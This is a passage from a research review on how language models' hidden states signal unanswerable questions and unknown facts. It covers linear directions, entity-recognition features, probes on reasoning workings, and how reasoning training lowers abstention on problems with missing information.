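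### A direction chosen for its effect

Slobodkin and colleagues first found a signal and then tested whether it affected the model's behaviour. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, chose a signal only if it influenced behaviour. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and every prompt told the model to check whether the question could be answered from the passage and to reply "unanswerable" if not.

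They started with many candidates. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, a chat model processes a few formatting tokens. At every layer and for each of these tokens, Lavi and colleagues took the usual difference between the average hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions. They then added each resulting direction to the model's hidden states on a separate set of questions and measured the probability p that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The winner was the direction with the highest average value of

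log(p / (1 − p)).

Lavi and colleagues found the best-performing directions near the middle of each network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma. To use a direction as a detector, they took its dot product with the hidden state for a new question and classed the question as unanswerable if the result exceeded a cut-off.

Steering confirmed that the direction affects abstention, but the effect was not selective. At the strongest positive setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At the strongest negative setting, the figures were 19.4% and 2.0%. Steering thus acts like a change in the abstention threshold, making the model more or less willing to answer any question. There was again no comparison with random directions. Because any direction that makes the model say "unanswerable" scores well under the selection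 rule, steering alone can't show that the direction represents answerability. The evidence for that is how accurately the direction detects unanswerable questions from the model's unaltered internal states.

The most informative comparison uses RepLiQA, a dataset of documents written about things that do not appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Although the prompt told Llama to abstain when necessary, it did so on only 41.9% of the unanswerable questions, while the direction flagged 96.1% of them. For Gemma, the figures were 33.1% and 90.7%. The direction also recognised 96.7% of the answerable questions for Llama and 87.4% for Gemma, so it was not just flagging everything. A direction derived from SQuAD 2.0, without any RepLiQA examples, still flagged 90.5% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 94.9% for Gemma.

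Here the models had permission to abstain, and hidden states computed under the same prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, so the fault lies mostly in how the models decide whether to answer. But on Natural Questions and MuSiQue, the direction contained nothing that Gemma had failed to act on. Lavi and colleagues report macro-average F1, the average of F1 for finding unanswerable questions and F1 for finding answerable ones. By this measure, Gemma's own replies scored 80.8 on Natural Questions and 79.2 on MuSiQue, against 80.6 and 75.9 for the detector.

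### The signal travels better than its threshold

Lavi and colleagues also compared their directions with classifiers trained using Slobodkin and colleagues' method, testing both on the dataset that supplied the training examples and on the other three. The table shows averages of macro-average F1. The averages for the other datasets were calculated from the published results for each pair of datasets.

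| | Llama, same dataset | Llama, other datasets | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 68.6 |
| Direction, original cut-off | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Direction, cut-off reset for each dataset | 83.7 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 79.2 |

The classifiers did better than the direction on the dataset they were trained on, but their scores fell by about 20 points on others. A classifier can use anything that separates its training examples, including features peculiar to one dataset, which probably explains much of the drop. With its original cut-off, the direction scored only 3 or 4 points higher than the classifiers on other datasets. The large improvement came from resetting the cut-off using labelled questions from the new dataset. The classifiers were not adjusted in this way, so the last row overstates the direction's advantage.

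The last row shows that much of the direction's error came from where its cut-off was set. With the original cut-off, Llama's SQuAD 2.0 direction caught 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but wrongly flagged 83.6% of the answerable ones. After Lavi and colleagues moved the cut-off, it caught 76.7% and wrongly flagged 22.8%. The ranking of the questions did not change. The MuSiQue direction had the opposite problem on SQuAD 2.0, where its original cut-off caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions. The results with the original cut-offs alone would have suggested that the signal did not transfer. Resetting a cut-off for a new task takes labelled examples, which may not exist.

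Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the remaining errors by hand and attributed 53 to the direction and 26 to wrong labels in the dataset. In one of the mislabeled examples, the question is where in the body the ileum is, and the passage describes it as the last part of the small intestine, yet the dataset labels the question unanswerable.

Lavi and colleagues also applied the directions to questions that came without a passage. SelfAware includes questions that are unanswerable because they are philosophical, depend on taste or have no scientific consensus. With a reset cut-off, F1 on this dataset ranged from 71 to 79, depending on which dataset had supplied the direction. CREPE consists of online forum questions that rest on false premises, like the one about Orwell writing *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. F1 on CREPE was only 59 to 62, even with a reset cut-off.

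## Names and facts a model does or does not know

Without a passage to consult, a model has to answer from what it learned in training, and the prompt doesn't indicate where that knowledge ends. Researchers have found hidden-state signals that mark part of this boundary. The signals work well when the model has learned almost nothing about a person or a film, but much less well when it has learned a lot about the person but not the fact in question.

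### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such signals with sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Because only a few features are active at a time, researchers can often work out what each one responds to.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature that responds to every known name and no unknown one scores 1. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.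 They judged each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that only picked out obscure basketball players would have scored poorly.

The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one is active on known names such as LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on made-up names such as the player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, although a few of those titles may have appeared in the data.

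Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. The unaltered model abstained on some of them, and adding the unknown-name feature raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types of name. Adding this feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature lowered abstention only slightly on average, but in some cases it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

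These pushes were about twice as large as the hidden states, so they don't show that the feature matters at its natural strength. Better evidence that it does comes from a second test, in which Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction. Abstention then fell sharply. Like the erasure of answerability from Flan-UL2, this suggests that the model normally relies on the direction when it abstains. The steering effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

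The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before Google trained it to hold conversations, yet these features also controlled abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training connected abstention to an existing mechanism for recognising names. If they are right, a model learns to recognise names during pretraining and learns when to abstain during later training, and a developer could improve one ability without changing the other.

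Language models use components called attention heads to copy information from one token to another, and some of these heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. If the feature activates by mistake for a known name, it could therefore stop the model from retrieving a fact it has, as well as making it decline to answer.

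### The default reply and what suppresses it

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers traced how features activate or suppress one another as the model produces a reply. They found a circuit, on by default, that makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. If the question contains a name the model recognises, "known entity" features become active and suppress this circuit, and the model answers.

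The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the "known answer" features. Michael Batkin is a name the model does not recognise, so it follows its default and declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

This circuit makes the model abstain by default, and the model answers only when there is evidence that it knows something. One might have expected the reverse, since a model's basic training rewards it for always guessing the next word, and the finding also surprised Anthropic's researchers.

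This description is probably incomplete. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the results for each prompt. The researchers had to push features well beyond their natural values to change the replies. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other pathways must contribute to the decision.

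### A familiar name with an unknown detail

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they kept the model from giving its default reply, which is to decline. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any interference, when they asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher.

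In the Karpathy answer, the decision in the circuit followed the signal as it normally does, although from outside the model seems to have ignored an internal signal of not knowing. The signal indicated that the name was familiar, but the question was about something else. The fault therefore lies mostly in detection, where the signal tracks the wrong property. A higher threshold would still have helped here, because the features were weaker than for a name the model knows well.

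Ferrando and colleagues' experiments would mostly miss this failure because they label whole names, rather than individual facts, as known or unknown. A film counts as known if the model gets the director and year right, even if it would invent the cast. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports a related case in which the model, in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering works on this false claim too.

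### Predicting success from the question

A signal about the whole question would be more useful. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states can predict, before it writes any of its answer, whether that answer will be right. This is similar to P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1.

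For each model, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of questions it answered correctly, did the same for questions it answered incorrectly, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference gave them a direction, and they scored new questions by their position along it. They found each model's direction using TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other question sets.

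They compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that predicts each model's success from a different model's numerical summary of the question's text. This classifier can learn which sorts of question tend to be hard, but it has no access to the hidden states. The other was the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
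|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so one can predict much of a model's success on trivia from the questions alone. On birth years and cities, the direction beat both alternatives for every model, which is good evidence that the direction picks up something about what the particular model knows.

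Other methods sometimes outperformed the direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the text classifier did better on Olympic medals. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence scored 0.91 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

The direction found on trivia questions ranks sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" well but fails on GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps. Directions found and tested on the same set of questions did reasonably well on every set, including GSM8K, so the hidden states do contain some signal for word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that recalling facts and reasoning through a calculation may involve different signals of likely success.

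A simpler explanation for why errors on word problems are hard to predict may be that whether the model will slip isn't settled until it attempts the calculation. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on a different set of maths problems and read them at several points. At the end of the question, the AUROC for predicting an error was 0.72 in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the tokens containing the answer, it was 0.92 and 0.95. For trivia, the improvement was smaller, from 0.76 to 0.85 in Mistral and from 0.77 to 0.83 in Llama.

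### Where "I don't know" falls

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions lay at the far negative end of the direction, beyond the questions that the models attempted and got wrong. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they found the direction, so one would expect these questions to score lower than those the models got right. But the method did not require them to score lower than the questions the models attempted and got wrong.

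Slobodkin and colleagues saw a similar ordering when answers were missing from passages. In both cases, the signal seems to affect the decision, but only the most extreme cases pass the threshold. The evidence from the trivia questions is a correlation, though, and a third property, such as how obscure a name is, could affect both the score and the reply.

Ferrando and colleagues found a modest but usable internal signal of errors on questions that a model went on to answer. They took the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, excluded every question on which it abstained, and looked for features whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature, measured before the answer began, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under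 investigation.

Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is famous, so the model was probably trained on plenty of text about him. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read such cases as near misses that fit a signal of confidence, but they also fit a signal of how familiar the subject is.

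### Detectors that work on related tasks

To test how widely error signals apply, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, common-sense puzzles, maths and film reviews, and tested every probe on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that models have a general representation of truth.

A simpler signal could explain most of this success. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the lowest probability among the answer's tokens predicts errors fairly well. When Orgad and colleagues subtracted this measure's performance from that of the probes, the probes rarely did better on an unfamiliar dataset. Their scoring was also generous, since a probe that ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order would have received a perfect score.

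After the subtraction, probes still transferred among datasets that require recalling facts, and among those that require common sense. This fits the table above, where a direction from trivia worked on birth years and cities but not on word problems, though it fits less well with the direction's success on simple arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues found a similar exception, in which a trivia probe transferred to maths but a maths probe did not transfer to trivia, and they do not explain it.

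Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a question's score on one did little to predict its score on another. They suspect that some of these directions capture quirks of a dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers. The trivia direction was the most widely useful, probably because trivia questions vary so much.

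### Recall without truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that all these signals depend mainly on whether a model is recalling something, and not much on whether its answer is true. In their leading example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama's name and Chicago often occur together in text. The right answer is Honolulu, but the model is still drawing on a real association, as it would for a correct answer. When it completes the same sentence about the unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it has no stored association to draw on.

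To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete. They then blocked the models' attention to the name and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. They labelled an error "associated" if its shift was larger than the average for right answers, because it depended heavily on the name, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

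They trained and tested detectors on each kind of error separately, always against right answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
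| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Detection is excellent for unassociated errors. For associated errors, the model's probabilities are no better than chance, and the probes are only somewhat better. Moving a threshold on the probabilities would therefore not help. Koriat and Goldsmith's students were in a similar position with the deceptive questions.

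Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes, but they were concentrated among well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up more than a quarter of the mistakes. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector will miss more errors in use than its score on a broad test suggests.

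This contrast is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed errors as associated when the answer depended on the name at least as much as a typical right answer does, so attention to the name predictably fails to distinguish these errors from right answers. They acknowledge this and point to evidence they did not use to assign the labels. Corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, disrupted associated errors about as much as right answers. In Llama, the name's hidden states were also about the same size for associated errors and right answers, and smaller for unassociated errors.

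Orgad and colleagues found independent evidence when they sorted questions by the models' behaviour instead. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times. Their probes achieved AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 in identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time. One would expect a misleading association to produce a repeated wrong answer, though such answers can have other causes.

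The same study also contains evidence that hidden states hold some information about truth. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question, and accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of the categories where the model did not favour the right answer. Some of that gain follows from how the categories are defined. For example, when a model gives one wrong answer most of the time, choosing its most common answer always fails, so no other method can do worse. But the probe also improved overall accuracy on all three tasks they tried. A model can therefore fail to use a signal in its hidden states, giving a wrong answer when that signal would favour a right one it sometimes produces.

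The two studies used different hidden states, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cheang and colleagues used the last token's state from the final layer only, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer's tokens, usually in middle to later layers. A better-placed probe might catch more associated errors. Cheang and colleagues also tested only small models completing short factual sentences, and they did not ask the models to state their confidence. Their probes scored 0.57 to 0.69, which suggests that the information about truth in these cases is faint rather than absent.

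Training a model to abstain works less well when its internal signal of not knowing is weak. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to abstain on 1,000 unassociated errors and keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors, about the same rate as on questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it abstained on 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

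## Reasoning models and maths problems with missing information

Researchers can look for signs of not knowing in a reasoning model's written working as well as in its hidden states. Liu and colleagues looked in both, using five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three were trained on the output of DeepSeek's large reasoning model R1, and two belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The title of their paper describes answering an unanswerable problem as erring "knowingly". That is accurate only if the model detected the flaw before answering, rather than merely being able to find it when told there is one.

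Liu and colleagues' main set of problems, SUM, comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025). Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable by deleting a condition, making one vague, adding an unrealistic one, referring to an object that isn't in the problem, or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the rewrites successful, so some problems in the full set are probably still answerable. Liu and colleagues took their main results from 284 rewritten problems that people had verified, plus 284 answerable ones. They also used 600 easier word problems from the UMWP dataset, half of them unanswerable.

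### Abstaining, inventing and not finishing

One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] but says only that ⊗ is an operation on two nonzero numbers. In one response, the model points out that ⊗ is undefined and ends with "I don't know". In another, it writes that there may not be enough information, considers whether the operation is associative, and keeps returning to the same sentence until it reaches the 10,000-token limit. The third outcome is an invented answer, as in the appliance problem, where the model makes up a handling charge.

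The table gives the share of the 284 unanswerable problems that ended in each way. The prompt allowed "I don't know" throughout.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

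For every model, most failures were unfinished responses, which don't give the user an answer but don't mislead them either. "Err knowingly" fits only the invented answers. On the easier word problems, however, the models usually finished, and invented answers were more common than unfinished responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B invented an answer to 49.7% of these problems and failed to finish 0.7%.

The token limit also affects these figures, because a model with more tokens might eventually have abstained or invented something. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the models ran out of tokens on answerable problems, so it is unclear how much of the failure to finish is due to missing information and how much is due to difficulty.

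### Interrupting the reasoning

To test whether the models were aware of the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the working in the failed cases and made the model give a final answer immediately. They interrupted unfinished responses wherever the model had written "wait", and the shorter workings behind invented answers at each paragraph break. The model could then reply "I don't know" in more than half of the unfinished cases. It could also do so in what they call a notable portion of the cases with invented answers, and more often in larger models.

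Long reasoning has many stopping points, and a problem seems to count if the model abstains at any of them, so some of these abstentions could be accidental. Across all stopping points, the models said "I don't know" less often on problems they failed than on problems where they eventually abstained. When they did say it on a failed problem, they also gave it a lower probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it. The finding is equally consistent with the models detecting the flaw less strongly on the problems they failed, as in Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of questions about passages.

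A model can easily say "I don't know" by chance, so Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each stop to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Another model compared each explanation with one written by GPT-4o. A high percentage of the explanations were correct for both kinds of failure.

This request tells the model that the problem has a flaw. A model that had noticed nothing may then search for the flaw, which is easy to find in many of these problems. The correct explanations therefore show that the models can find the missing condition, but not that they had found it before the request.

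Liu and colleagues do not report how often the models invent a flaw when asked the same question about sound problems. This control matters because if the models invent flaws in most sound problems, their claim that something is missing is weak evidence that it is.

Reasoning models may express doubt in their working on a non-negligible share of answerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, along with those in the final answer, more of the apparent abstentions fell on answerable questions. The effect was especially strong for s1, a model whose method encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own working.

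### A probe on the working

The second test used linear probes and no leading question. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 tokens from the model's reasoning on each training problem and trained a probe on the model's attention outputs at those tokens. For a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning progressed and passed 0.8 by the end for most models.

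The same probes, trained only on SUM, had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on the word problems, so they can't have relied entirely on quirks in how o3-mini rewrites a problem.

Late in the model's reasoning, though, its hidden states also reflect what it has already written. If it has repeatedly written that a value is missing, a probe may be detecting those sentences, and a classifier given only the text might do as well. Liu and colleagues did not test such a classifier. They also report accuracy for all problems together, not separately for those on which the model abstained and those on which it failed to. The best evidence that the signal is present when the model fails to abstain comes from using the probe to prevent those failures.

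### Monitoring and intervening

In the first stage of their remedy, a program checks the probe's average at the end of each segment of the model's reasoning, such as a passage that ends with "wait". In the second, if the estimated probability that the problem is unanswerable exceeds a threshold, the program inserts an instruction and has the model finish early. The instruction tells the model not to make assumptions, mentions signs that information may be missing, and tells it to reply "I don't know" if any step depends on a missing value. The threshold was 0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for the word problems.

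| Model | SUM: abstained on unanswerable | SUM: right on answerable | UMWP: abstained on unanswerable | UMWP: right on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
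| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

The program intervenes only when the probe's estimate is high enough. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention on SUM rose by 44 points, so the probe must have found a signal on many problems that the unaltered model failed. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

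The models also mostly gave good reasons for the extra abstentions. In Liu and colleagues' results on SUM, they gave the right reason for roughly 84–88% of abstentions after the intervention, compared with 85–92% before it. The reason matters because a model can decline to answer but ask for information the problem doesn't need, as in an example from *Abstain-R1* (2026).

False alarms may have been more common than the small loss of accuracy suggests. The models already got 30–39% of the answerable SUM problems wrong, and abstaining on those would not have lowered their accuracy.

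Liu and colleagues then replaced the probe with simpler triggers. One version made the model answer at stopping points and intervened as soon as it said "I don't know". On SUM, this raised abstention less than the probe did for all five models, reaching 53.1% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 41.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also lowered accuracy on answerable problems by up to 6 points, from 70.4% to 64.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This drop is the closest the paper comes to measuring how often models wrongly treat answerable problems as flawed. The models must have said "I don't know" on some answerable problems they would otherwise have solved, but the drop doesn't show how often they said it on answerable problems they would have got wrong anyway.

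Requiring three "I don't know" replies in a row, or one with a confidence above 0.95, reduced accuracy less than acting on the first such reply, but also raised abstention less on SUM. On the word problems, the probe had no clear advantage for the Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B, acting on the first "I don't know" raised abstention to 91.3%, compared with 87.3% for the probe, but accuracy on answerable problems was 3.7 points lower.

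Another ablation removed one part of the intervention at a time. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 43.3% of the SUM problems with the instruction but no early finish, and on 26.1% with an early finish but no instruction.

The version without the instruction helps show whether the models knowingly fail to abstain. If a model knew that a problem had no answer and only failed to stop, stopping it should produce an abstention. For Qwen3-8B, the early finish cut unfinished responses from 36.3% to 10.6%, but abstentions rose by 12.0 points and invented answers by 13.7. Across the five models, roughly half to two-thirds of the reduction in unfinished responses became abstentions, and the rest became invented answers. Many of these models had a signal that a probe could read, but when stopped early without the instruction, they were about as likely to invent an answer as to abstain.

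The instruction gives the model the probe's result as well as encouragement. Liu and colleagues don't report what happens when every problem gets the instruction, which would show how much of the selectivity comes from the models rather than the probe.

### Counting what the models wrote

Checking whether a model mentions the gap unprompted avoids the leading question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models above, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, using questions on maths, history, science and medicine. Another language model, whose judgements were checked against those of human annotators, assessed whether the working recognised that something was missing.

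| Model and method | Recognised the gap | Abstained | Abstained after recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unaltered | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| With a prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| Trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, unaltered | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| With a prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| Trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

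The unaltered models failed at both steps. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B failed to abstain on 81.4% of the unanswerable questions. On about two-thirds of those, the model never recognised the gap in its working, and on the other third it did but answered anyway. For Qwen3-30B, the split was about 60 to 40. These figures assume that a model which abstained had recognised the gap, as it had in all 200 abstentions that annotators checked. A model may also have an internal signal of the gap that it doesn't write down, so the written working probably understates how often models detect the gap.

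Failures in the decision to abstain were easier to fix. With a prompt to check first whether all the necessary information was there, the models abstained in over 90% of the cases where they recognised that some was missing, up from about 40%. Without this prompt, they may have answered because the user seemed to want an answer, as Flan-T5 may have done without the hint. That can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on only 37% of Liu and colleagues' SUM problems even when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

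Gu and colleagues' own method trains the model to write a verdict, answerable or unanswerable, before it starts solving, and to stop if the verdict is unanswerable. Almost by design, the model then abstains close to 100% of the time once it recognises that a question is unanswerable. Nearly all the remaining failures are cases where the model doesn't recognise this, which still happened on 27% of the questions for Qwen3-30B.

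Before this training, the two models attempted every well-defined question. Afterwards, they abstained on 7.6% and 5.3% of them, and their accuracy on the full set of well-defined questions fell by 5.0 and 4.1 points. These abstention rates measure false alarms directly, though only after training.

### What training for reasoning does to abstention

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In Song and colleagues' version, a right answer to an answerable problem scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If every training problem has an answer, the ideal confidence threshold for answering is 0.

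They trained four small models this way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three abstained on 1% or fewer afterwards. They counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as abstaining, so a model that described the gap in other words got no credit.

In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers began with 1, so the erased number was 7. Without that condition, both 7 and 37 fit the facts, but the trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

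When Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on them, three of the four models abstained on 79–85% of the UMWP problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, abstained on only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to improve. Accuracy on answerable maths fell by at most 5 percentage points on four of the five tests, and by up to 10 points on the fifth, a set of 40 competition problems.

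The two instruction-tuned models often learned to abstain within the first 50 training steps, perhaps because they could already detect the gaps and only had to learn that abstaining was acceptable. Such training also seems to improve detection, or at least make the model more likely to write down what it detects. When Gu and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B similar training, its written recognition of gaps rose from 45.3% to 64.7%, and it abstained more often.

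Kirichenko and colleagues found the same harm from reasoning training in larger models. They compared two reasoning models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and were worse at abstaining even on maths and science questions. Letting s1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

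Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models saved after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, reduced abstention overall. But for questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example replies. The researchers suspect that those examples included few questions with missing context.

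They conclude that current models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty", which is nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' view. Their results don't quite support that conclusion. The reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their working than in their final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised abstention without a significant loss of precision, which would be hard if the models couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

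Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six newer pairs of reasoning and chat models, using a prompt that warned of missing information. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining relative to answering. When a model mentioned missing information in its working, it did so within about the first quarter and then carried on.

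To discourage this, they trained four models with a reward of

0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. The fraction is the share of the working that comes after that sentence. Abstention improved in all four models, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points on average. A reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, at a similar cost, so the models did not need the penalty for carrying on in order to learn to abstain. Its clearest benefit was shorter working.

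### Models from 2026

More capable models still answer many questions that lack information. The leading models that Gu and colleagues tested in May 2026 solved most of the well-defined questions but abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of the incomplete ones.

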